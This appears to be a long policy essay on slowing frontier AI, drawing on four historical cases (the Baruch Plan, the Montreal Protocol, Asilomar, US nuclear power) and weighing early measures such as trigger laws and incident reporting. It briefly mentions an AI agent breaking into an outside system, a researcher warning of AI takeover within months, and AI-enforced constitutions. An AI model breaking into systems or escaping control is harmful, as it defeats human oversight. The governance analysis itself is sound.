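Support can also create authority. The formula uses the probability of support given that somebody already has the power to order a wait, but in a democracy the support often comes first. After a serious accident, Congress might pass in weeks a law it would otherwise debate for years. A campaign to raise support could then do much more good than the table shows.

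A single actor can sometimes act without the formula. Anthropic's managers could start the 14-day wait without Congress or a majority of voters because they control the models, the usage records and the staff. But the same managers can end the experiment, and it covers only one company.

Most importantly, the three factors leave out whether the option is any good. If only careful companies waited, the least careful one could take the lead. A less usable option might also be more valuable. A 0.168 chance of a two-month delay gives an average delay of about ten days, while an international agreement with only a 2% chance of achieving a five-year delay would give about 36. That percentage is invented too, and not every month of delay is equally valuable, but people who consider only what is likely to pass may overlook the better option.

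Lifland raises a similar doubt about the plan's last principle. In September, Amodei suggested either limiting the compute that companies use for capability research or blocking models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. Amodei now prefers blocking models, because it rewards companies for making them safer. Lifland would rather limit compute because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes about which models are safe enough, although he agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous ones.

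### How the factors change one another

Advances in AI have already changed what some experts want. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people reconsidered their forecasts after METR's November report on Anthropic. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Many others remained sceptical. Quinnipiac's polls suggest that the general public reacts more slowly.

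Public opinion then changes institutions, most directly where people can vote on a single question. November's local votes to ban or restrict data centres are the clearest example, though none of them would make a developer wait before using a new model. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats, who won control in the same elections, are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Few voters chose candidates because of AI, so the result is not a mandate for that legislation.

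Institutions can also steer the technology. Anthropic has postponed training its next model and moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 others are now following them. Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The transferred staff's achievements may therefore matter more than the new start date.

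The technology also enriches companies that resist some of these rules. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier developers need, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. In early December Huang privately briefed two House committees, and he was due to appear before a Senate committee that week. This shows that Nvidia has access to lawmakers, but not that Huang changed anyone's mind. AI has also enriched Anthropic, which helps fund campaigns for stricter rules.

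How legislators write a rule partly determines which companies will fight it. Parekh points out that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas Amodei's capability thresholds would not. Nvidia would therefore have much more reason to oppose the compute limits that Lifland prefers.

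## What four earlier technologies show

The history of four dangerous technologies offers a rough check on the idea that restraint needs tools, authority and support all at once. In 1946 governments failed to put atomic energy under international control. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments on genes, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. American utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors by the late 1970s, although no law required it.

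Four famous cases cannot establish a general rule, and choosing encryption or the internet instead might lead to other conclusions. AI also differs from all four. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works on lessons from nuclear history. Hatz thinks the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because understanding why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

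### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, a year before Hiroshima, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about a nuclear arms race. The US government formed a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal in January 1946 to study international control. Its advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished a detailed plan by March.

They thought inspections alone would not be enough. Under their plan, a new United Nations agency would own all the raw material for bombs and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants across several countries so that no country would be left defenceless if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still run their own power stations, using "denatured" fuel that would not work in a bomb. But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing of this kind is not technically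 possible, although the experts believed it was.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, largely because Congress would accept him, and Baruch made it tougher. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its atomic resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Baruch presented the plan in June 1946, and within days the Soviet Union proposed instead to destroy all atomic bombs within three months and keep the veto. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Together, the two countries had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

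Americans favoured international limits on atomic bombs in general but doubted the details, much as they do with AI. In October 1945, 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% supported control through the UN Security Council. A month earlier, about 70% had opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, even though 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long.

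Historians disagree about how much the American terms mattered. One view is that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda and expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that Soviet leaders rejected it because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version, since he was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would have refused.

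Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the failure. That seems right, because even a fairer plan would have needed inspections, and inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets to its air force.

Secrecy made American officials overconfident. In 1944 two senior science officials predicted that other countries could catch up within about four years, which proved accurate. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to take much longer, and few people had enough information to contradict him. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. Even military planners did not know how many bombs the country had. A plan from January 1946 called for 196, but at the end of that year there were about seven.

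### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. American companies soon began removing them from sprays, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The change was easy because pump sprays were a cheap alternative.

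Progress then stalled. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that new estimates in the early 1980s lowered the expected loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, stopped funding its research on substitutes.

Diplomats kept working anyway, and in March 1985 they completed the Vienna Convention. ADST, an American association that records diplomatic history, describes it as a simple framework for cooperation and research. It said very little about emissions. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that was much worse than anyone had predicted. Negotiators already had a treaty to build on when this opportunity for new policy came, and they completed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

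The Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 and restricted CFC trade with countries that did not join. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban. Production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade.

The main dispute is whether substitutes made the agreement possible or the agreement produced the substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that American manufacturers were already moving to safe alternatives. Some evidence supports this, since DuPont identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth.

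*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested the claim by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes, and comparing them with those for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not rising. The protocol then appears to have increased patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%, or by 135% and 180% using a more cautious method. The rise was gradual. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would probably have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed.

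These accounts are mostly consistent. Chemists knew which molecules might work, but still had to test them for toxicity and adapt them to thousands of products. DuPont expected the substitutes to cost 5–10 times as much as CFCs, so hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs were legal. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that this is why DuPont began supporting international limits in 1986. CFCs earned it little profit, and a worldwide rule would create a market for products that DuPont was unusually good at developing. DuPont also feared a strict American law that would not apply to its foreign competitors.

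Public alarm best explains the timing of the agreement. In 1980 US regulators proposed wider limits on CFCs, and chemists already knew of possible substitutes, but the proposal was not adopted. By 1986 alarm about the ozone hole had changed the politics, even though scientists did not establish that CFCs caused the hole until March 1988. The agreement probably worked so much better than most climate agreements have because of the prospect of affordable substitutes, not because of alarm.

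### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could splice DNA from one organism into another. An experiment that put frog genes into bacteria made other scientists worry that genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape from a laboratory. The experiment also encouraged entrepreneurs, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) recounts.

The biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues in April 1974, and on 26 July they published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause some experiments. Time's *Doomsday* explains that the pause covered only those that seemed most dangerous, such as work with animal tumour viruses. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

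In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed to replace the pause with safety rules, under which riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 that its grant holders had to follow.

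The pause worked without inspectors or a law. The field was small, and a scientist gained little from an experiment that colleagues would condemn when it was published. Most of the public had no part in the decision. Politicians became involved later. In 1976, for example, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend some of the work.

A small field does not guarantee restraint. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their nuclear fission research secret, but a team in Paris published its results. The biologists also had an easier task. They gave up a few kinds of experiment for seven months, and the first major company in their field, Genentech, was not founded until 1976.

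People still argue about whether Asilomar is a good model. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the history of the NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves. A critical essay on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society calls the meeting's reputation "near-mythic" and says it gave rise to the idea that scientists should govern their own work. Neither side can point to a disaster the rules prevented. The experiments proved less dangerous than many had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers will stop briefly when respected colleagues ask them to, but we can learn little from it about how they would behave if stopping cost billions of dollars.

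### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors years earlier, though many people think the accident ended reactor building in the country. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) shows that utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, four in 1975, two in 1978 and none from 1979 to 1982. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 reactors, 52 of them before 1979.

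The main cause was that people needed less electricity than utilities had expected. Until 1973 utilities forecast that peak demand would grow by about 7% a year, which would double it in a decade. Then the Arab oil embargo raised energy prices and slowed the economy. By the early 1980s the forecasts had fallen to between 1.8% and 4.2%, depending on the region.

Utilities blamed lower demand forecasts for about half of the cancellations. Trouble raising money contributed to 44, and regulation contributed to 37 but was never the only reason. These answers are more believable because managers might have preferred to blame regulators rather than their own forecasts. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also listed slower demand growth first among the reasons for cancelling or delaying power plants of all kinds.

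Opposition and regulation still mattered. In 1976 California banned new nuclear sites until somebody solved the waste problem. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and required evacuation plans, which gave local governments more influence. According to Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, the Shoreham plant on Long Island took 12 years and $4.2 billion to build. The county refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the finished plant never operated commercially.

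Some writers put most of the blame on regulators. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* cites a seven-country comparison that found American construction costs rose largely because of new rules after Three Mile Island. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, blames both "activist regulation" and government subsidies that encouraged utilities to build larger and more varied designs in the 1960s. Regulation after 1979 may well explain why the remaining plants became so expensive, but it cannot explain why orders collapsed in 1975. Earlier rules and protests, though, had probably already made plants slower to build and riskier to finance.

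When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union on 26 April 1986, there was little nuclear expansion left to stop in the United States. Two years earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had called nuclear power an option that no utility "would seriously consider". Public opinion had a much clearer effect in Italy, where people voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987 and the last reactors had closed by 1990. The French had similar technology and heard the same news, but their government kept building reactors.

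### The four cases compared

| | Baruch Plan | Montreal Protocol | Recombinant DNA | US nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools or substitutes | Inspections too intrusive, safe fuel impossible | Promising chemicals, not yet ready for most uses | Secure laboratories, weakened bacteria | Coal plants, and less need for new plants of any kind |
| Authority | Nobody above the two rivals | Governments, backed by trade restrictions | Respected colleagues, then the main funder | Utilities, with federal and state regulators |
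| Public attitudes | For control in principle, divided on how | Alarmed by the ozone hole | Mostly uninvolved | Increasingly opposed |
| Prepared beforehand | A new UN and a plan written in two months | Vienna Convention, US experience with sprays | A scientific meeting on laboratory hazards in 1973 | A licensing system that coped badly with new safety problems |
| Result | No agreement, arms race | Production down more than 80% in a decade | Seven-month pause, then safety rules | 100 cancellations by 1982 |
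| Factor that seems decisive | Institutions | Technology, with public alarm deciding the timing | Institutions | None of the three at first |

Recombinant DNA is the clearest case of success without one of the three factors, because the scientists did not need the public's support. The multiplicative formula for the 90-day wait holds only if "support" means support from the people who have to comply. That support was easy to get from a small group of biologists. For AI, it would have to include investors and rival developers, and voters might have to overrule them.

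The Montreal Protocol succeeded even though substitutes for CFCs were not fully developed when governments signed it. Most of the work on substitutes came afterwards, because the agreement made that work profitable. A government that waits for perfect verification tools before it negotiates over AI may therefore wait too long, although a promise to cut CFCs was much easier to check than a promise not to train a model.

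Nuclear power shows that a technology's growth can slow without anyone deciding to restrain it. Weak demand and high borrowing costs caused most of the early slowdown. Something similar could happen to AI if developers' revenue fell far short of what they had spent on data centres. But investors would be reacting to profits rather than danger, so the slowdown might not come when it was needed and might end once investment recovered.

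### What carries over to AI

The Baruch Plan suggests that the order of concessions matters. If an AI treaty required China to declare its smuggled chips before the United States accepted any limit on its own models, Chinese leaders could object much as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Boudreaux notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that equal military power might have made a bargain easier in the 1940s.

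This conflicts with the usual advice to build a lead over China first. A larger lead lets the leader take more precautions in the race model, but in a negotiation it may make the leader less willing to compromise and the follower less willing to accept. A government that wants both precautions and an agreement might do better to keep a modest lead and offer terms it would accept if it were behind. Equality may also be less stabilising for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because extra warheads add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

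Private ownership makes AI more like CFCs than like the early atomic bomb, which governments controlled. DuPont's conduct suggests that an agreement can work even if the companies supporting it expect to profit from it. But DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, while a frontier developer that agrees to slow down has no obvious substitute for a more capable model, unless customers will pay extra for a thoroughly tested model.

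A larger difference is how fast AI is advancing. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the ozone hole was reported, which was quick for a treaty. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would double nearly eight times in that period. The protocol started with a modest limit that later meetings tightened. That approach would work for AI only if the meetings were months apart rather than years.

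AI models are also far easier to copy than reactors or chemical plants. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests nuclear-style international governance for dangerous AI that needs large resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, Vermeer suggests something closer to the governance of genetic engineering. A model can move from the first group to the second when its developer publishes its parameters. Everyone who has downloaded a copy would then have to show restraint, rather than a few companies or 150 scientists at a conference.

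## What can be shaped in advance

A developer can most easily control who gets a downloadable model before publishing it, but that is also when people know least about how it will be used. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this kind of problem the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can still change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects on society. By the time they can see those effects, businesses and habits have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

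Shen (2026) argues that AI makes Collingridge's dilemma worse because it changes quickly, is hard to see inside and spreads across many industries. But people have often managed new technologies reasonably well. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that managing a risk takes both knowledge of the harm and the ability to act on it, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. For example, chemists already understand the pollutants a new engine emits, even if the engine itself is unfamiliar. Nuclear power was Collingridge's clearest example of the dilemma. Engineers could not reliably calculate the chance of a rare accident, but a small number of competent organisations ran the plants and could add several layers of protection. Parson counts the result as a success, except for nuclear waste and the theft of material for weapons.

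Frontier AI is like nuclear power in that a few companies develop it at large sites, but it is harder to manage in other ways. Parson put AI among technologies whose single name covers many different activities, so a rule aimed at "AI" can easily miss the dangerous uses and restrict harmless ones. Many of its harms also depend on how people choose to use it, which nobody can learn in a laboratory.

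### Why early choices persist

Path dependence is the main reason to act before the effects are clear. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates it with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 500 of each, an extra red ball raises that chance only to 50.05%. The proportions eventually settle, but nobody can predict where, and the first few draws matter most.

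Pierson borrows four causes of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur, and all four would apply to a national system for reporting AI incidents. Setting it up costs money that nobody wants to spend twice. Staff get better at using it. As each company adopts the standard form, the others have more reason to adopt it too, because investigators can then compare cases. Companies that expect the system to last also design their own procedures around it. A better system introduced five years later would have to overcome all of this.

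The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object that avoidable mistakes of this kind are rare, because investors can profit by backing the better alternative. Pierson replies that this correction works much less well in politics, where nobody can patent a good regulator and profit from it, politicians have short time horizons, and the rules of most institutions favour the status quo.

Still, not every early choice lasts. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, warns that people apply the term to almost any process with increasing returns. President Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs was revoked within 15 months. The EU's AI Act looks more durable, which is an advantage only where its rules are right. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, predicts that the Act will be difficult to amend.

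Advanced AI could make some choices last far longer than any law has. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant government might train an AI to enforce a constitution and put it in charge of the police and army. The government would keep copies in several places and regularly reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify the other's systems. This is speculative and would need a far better understanding of AI models than anyone has now, but if it became possible, a mistake in the first version could be permanent.

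### Five tests for early work

A government or funder deciding what to prepare can ask five things about each measure:

- **Lead time:** How long does it take before the measure works? Slow measures have to start first.
- **Persistence:** Will it still be there when people need it?
- **Direction:** How confident can anyone be that it will help rather than do harm?
- **Independence:** Can one company, government or funder do it alone?
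- **Additionality:** Would somebody else do it anyway?

The table applies these tests to measures that people have proposed or begun. The entries are rough judgements because most measures are too new to have clear results.

| Measure | Lead time | Persistence | Main way it could do harm | Can one actor do it alone? | Would others do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that start at a capability threshold | A year or more | High | A badly chosen threshold gives false confidence | No, it takes a legislature | Partly |
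| Emergency powers | A year or more | High | A leader could misuse them | No, it takes a legislature | Only after a disaster, probably |
| Rehearsals | Weeks | Low, as staff move on | Little | Yes | Unclear |
| Compulsory incident reporting | About a year | High | Companies may search less hard for incidents | A single state can | Largely |
| Outside evaluators | Months | Low while voluntary | A good report may reassure people too much | Yes, any developer | Partly |
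| Verification research | Months to years | High | Governments could use the tools for surveillance | Yes | Mostly not |
| Coordination tools | Months | Moderate, as better AI may replace them | A small group could use them to take power | Yes | Mostly not |
| Public information | Weeks | Low | Alarm may produce crude laws or a faster race | Yes | Largely |

Measures that one actor can start quickly are often easy to abandon. Verification research is the main exception, because engineers keep a working design when the government changes. That makes it unusually attractive for a funder who cannot influence a legislature.

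### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can pass a law now that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated level of capability. Forethought's Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse favour such commitments because they impose little burden if the danger never arrives. Somebody has to design and run the tests, but developers can carry on as before until a model crosses the threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without an agreed marker, each advance may seem too small to justify a response.

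The EU already has a trigger based on the compute used in training, which is easier to measure than capability but a poorer guide to danger. In the United States, Amodei's November plan includes capability thresholds, but Congress has not passed it. There is therefore almost no experience of how a capability trigger would work in a dispute.

Even a law that takes effect only when models reach a capability threshold can come too late. Suppose legislators set the threshold at a time horizon ten times today's. If the horizon keeps growing at its recent rate, models will reach the threshold in about a year, so a bill that took 18 months to come into force would be about six months late. Legislators would need to set the threshold higher or include a provision for models that had already passed it.

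Emergency powers raise the same timing problem, with a greater risk of abuse. The shutdown power in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act might save weeks in a crisis, but a president could also use it against a company that had offended him. Congress could reduce that risk by making each order expire within days unless a court or another body renewed it.

Governments can hold rehearsals without passing a new law. A ministry could send its own staff an invented warning from a developer and time how long it took to reach someone able to act. Australia learned from the Medicare breach that its route to the prime minister's office was slow. An afternoon's exercise with a few officials might have exposed this earlier. However, an exercise tests only the situations its designers think of, and Australia's existing procedures were based on the assumption that the intruder would be a malicious hacker.

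### Reports and outside evaluators

Incident reporting is the measure governments are most likely to adopt without further persuasion. California and the EU already require it and Australia plans to, so another campaign for reporting in general would add little. A campaign to close gaps in these rules might add more, for example by getting California to require reports when an AI agent breaks into an outside system without hurting anyone.

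Finding incidents is more expensive than reporting them, as OpenAI discovered when it searched its records for other breaches. A law that punishes late reports but does not require a search could give companies a reason not to look, so the law needs to require both searching and prompt reporting.

Outside evaluators can start sooner because they need only a developer's permission, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give. METR's report on Anthropic has already changed some forecasts, but the company kept important evidence out of the public version. A legal right of access would be harder to withdraw than a promise, and could also settle who decides what the public sees.

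Governments would still need people who can do the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse complain that rigid hiring procedures often reject skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. They suggest reforming those procedures and paying experts more, which a ministry can start doing before it knows which AI danger will come first.

### Research, tools and public information

Verification research is still at the pilot stage. Some useful steps are cheap, such as setting up a network of servers to check chips' locations. Tamper-resistant meters inside chips will take much longer. Work on them should start early if AI may take decades to become transformative, but working on external devices is a better use of the next year.

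Coordination tools are also unproven. Forethought thinks developers can gain time by preparing data, interfaces and future users before the underlying models are good enough. This matters particularly in government, where MacAskill and Moorhouse observed in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best public models. Agreements on confidentiality and staff training could remove that delay, but another negotiation tool would not.

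Journalists, campaigners and companies already publish a great deal about AI. It may be more useful to publish information that only a few people have, such as how much of a developer's research AI now does. A company can release those figures on its own, and officials who already understand them will need less explanation in a crisis.

### Which moment to prepare for

People disagree about which stage of AI's development this work should target. Forethought argues for giving more attention to the first large changes AI brings to the economy, science or decision-making. These changes are easier to predict than later ones. Early problems also get less attention because fewer people are working on AI now than probably will be later. Only people working today can prepare for the first change, while those who live through it can also help prepare for the second.

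Someone who expects a sudden intelligence explosion can use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. If AI changes little before the explosion, most people will not have prepared, so each person who has could make an unusually large difference. The world would also look much like today's, which would make planning easier.

The less likely a scenario is, the more good preparing for it must do to be the better choice. Suppose each kind of work is useful only in its own scenario. If a sudden explosion has a 20% chance, preparing for it is better only if that work would do more than four times as much good in an explosion as the alternative would do without one. If the chance is 50%, it only has to do more good than the alternative.

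Forethought doubts that people are well placed to help in a sudden explosion. In a footnote to *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a newsletter version of the same essay, it calls this a subjective judgement and says the proposed measures often seem underwhelming. That is honest, but it is a weak argument because better proposals might exist.

Events in 2026 give a stronger reason to doubt the argument. More than 1,200 AI workers have signed a letter about accelerating development, and the head of a leading developer wants a law to slow it, so a sudden explosion is no longer a neglected worry. This attention does not necessarily lead to preparation, but newcomers to this work are probably more common than the argument assumes.

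There are also limits to how well early changes can be predicted. Forethought quotes a 1991 prediction, from an optimistic case for publishing linked documents by computer, that reaching an audience as large as television's would take "a long time, perhaps never". The web did it within a couple of decades. Even enthusiasts can misjudge a technology that already exists, so plans for the next few years should not depend on one sequence of events.

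### What cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept the argument that people should concentrate on making advanced AI safe and leave all other problems to the AI. For example, a chemist who spends years searching for drugs by hand may only find them sooner than if everyone had waited for an AI that could do the search in a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which will probably come late, though they want a few people to understand it.

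Other problems will arrive before any AI can solve them. A politician or executive might seize power with the help of AI that is far from superintelligent. A later, wiser system could not easily undo this, because the people who had seized power would control it.

In other cases, the opportunity to deal with a problem comes before the problem does. Rules on autonomous weapons may set precedents for much larger robot armies. The main treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so an agreement made this decade could govern a far richer space industry. Elections and appointments also happen on a fixed schedule. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the American president will almost certainly be the one elected in 2024.

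Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China might each promise to share its benefits and respect the other's sovereignty, because a guaranteed fifth of an enormous gain looks better than a one-in-five chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. AI researchers also have influence over their employers that they would mostly lose once AI could do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they use it by organising and refusing to work for developers that cross certain lines.

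The main objection is that AI labour will soon far exceed whatever people do now. Suppose ten researchers spend two years designing rules for AI agents. If a developer later assigned the equivalent of 10,000 researchers to the same question, they would match those hours in less than a day. Forethought concedes that AI labour could overtake current work on later changes in this way, and uses this as another reason to concentrate on early ones.

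The objection applies mainly to work that consists of thinking. AI could redraft a reporting law in seconds, but it could not make the law take effect two years ago, give an inspector two years of experience, or install devices in data centres that refuse entry. A forecasting tool's track record falls in between. Developers could in theory train a model on old data in date order and test its predictions against what happened next, although MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this might not work well. Early research can still be valuable if somebody uses it before the AI labour arrives, so a paper that a legislator is waiting for is more worthwhile than one with no immediate use.

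### Broad improvements and targeted measures

Beckstead (2013), in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, asked whether people should prepare for specific challenges or improve humanity's ability to handle whatever comes. A law about one dangerous capability is a targeted attempt, while better education and a more competent civil service are broad ones. The entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, adds that broad work relies on benefits nobody can foresee in detail.

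According to the EA Forum, supporters of broad work cite its apparently better historical record. Somebody in 1900 who wanted to help the people of 2026 could have done much more by supporting schools than by guessing at the dangers of computers. But we can learn little from that comparison about people who already know of a particular danger. The diplomats who limited CFCs did more for the ozone layer than a general improvement in education would have.

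The choice also depends on how much time is left before transformative AI. A school reform begun next year would hardly affect anyone in power in 2027, but could make a real difference by 2050. If forecasters disagree by decades, it makes sense for some funders to support slow reforms like this and others to support work that takes effect sooner.

Most plans are partly broad and partly narrow. *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?* gives the example of a campaign on education policy, which needs one change in the law before it can bring many kinds of benefits. Similarly, hiring more technical staff for a regulator is a specific administrative decision, but the same people could investigate a runaway agent, test a model for biological risks or notice a problem nobody had predicted. Combining a narrow action with broad benefits is especially valuable when people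 can't agree on the danger.

### Keeping options open

Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies and policies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct with little loss. He did not think better forecasts would solve the dilemma of control. He preferred several small projects to one enormous one, even if the large one was more efficient, because a society can abandon a small project without losing much.

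He also warned that acting on a forecast can make it seem correct. Energy planners expected demand to grow and built power stations in case it did. Consumers then used the extra electricity, which seemed to confirm the forecast. AI companies could repeat this with data centres, and the sunk cost would make it harder for governments to choose slower development later.

Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining who should count as affected by a technology or how those people could gain real influence. Keeping options open can also become an excuse for deciding nothing, and waiting closes options too, because developers keep training models while governments wait. Some measures work only because people believe they will last. Chemical companies increased their research on CFC substitutes after governments had committed themselves to cuts, and they might have done much less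 if they had thought the policy could end the following year.

As a compromise, Parson proposes adopting controls early but letting officials tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn more. For example, Congress could decide now that companies must wait before using a new model in their own research, and who will enforce the wait. An agency could then adjust the length and the threshold. Parson acknowledges that this would move some power from elected representatives to technical experts. Companies would need a way to appeal, and voters would need a way to hold the experts to account. These are real drawbacks, but a number fixed in 2026 could be useless by the time the law took effect.

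### How far each factor responds to effort

The evidence that deliberate effort works is clearest for technology, where research on CFC substitutes followed the Montreal Protocol. But that research was funded by companies that the treaty had given a new market, whereas a charity funding a verification device has no such market.

Institutions are harder to change, but the changes last longer. Many successful and failed laws are well documented, but it is rarely clear from these cases how much any one campaign contributed. Reformers tend to remember the campaigns that preceded a victory, and similar campaigns that achieved nothing leave fewer records.

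The evidence on how far public opinion can be shaped is confusing. Chatbots can change people's views considerably in experiments, yet the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly moved since 2023, despite rapid progress and constant news coverage. Perhaps competing messages cancel out, or perhaps most people who were going to worry already do. Opposition to local data centres rose sharply in 2026, but nobody has separated the effect of campaigns from that of electricity bills.

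Even a lasting change in attitudes might not lead to action, since far more people say they would sign a petition about AI than actually sign one. Funders know least about whether attitudes lead to action, but they could study this fairly cheaply. They could pay for an information campaign in randomly chosen towns and, a year later, compare how many residents had contacted a legislator about AI in those towns and in similar towns without the campaign.
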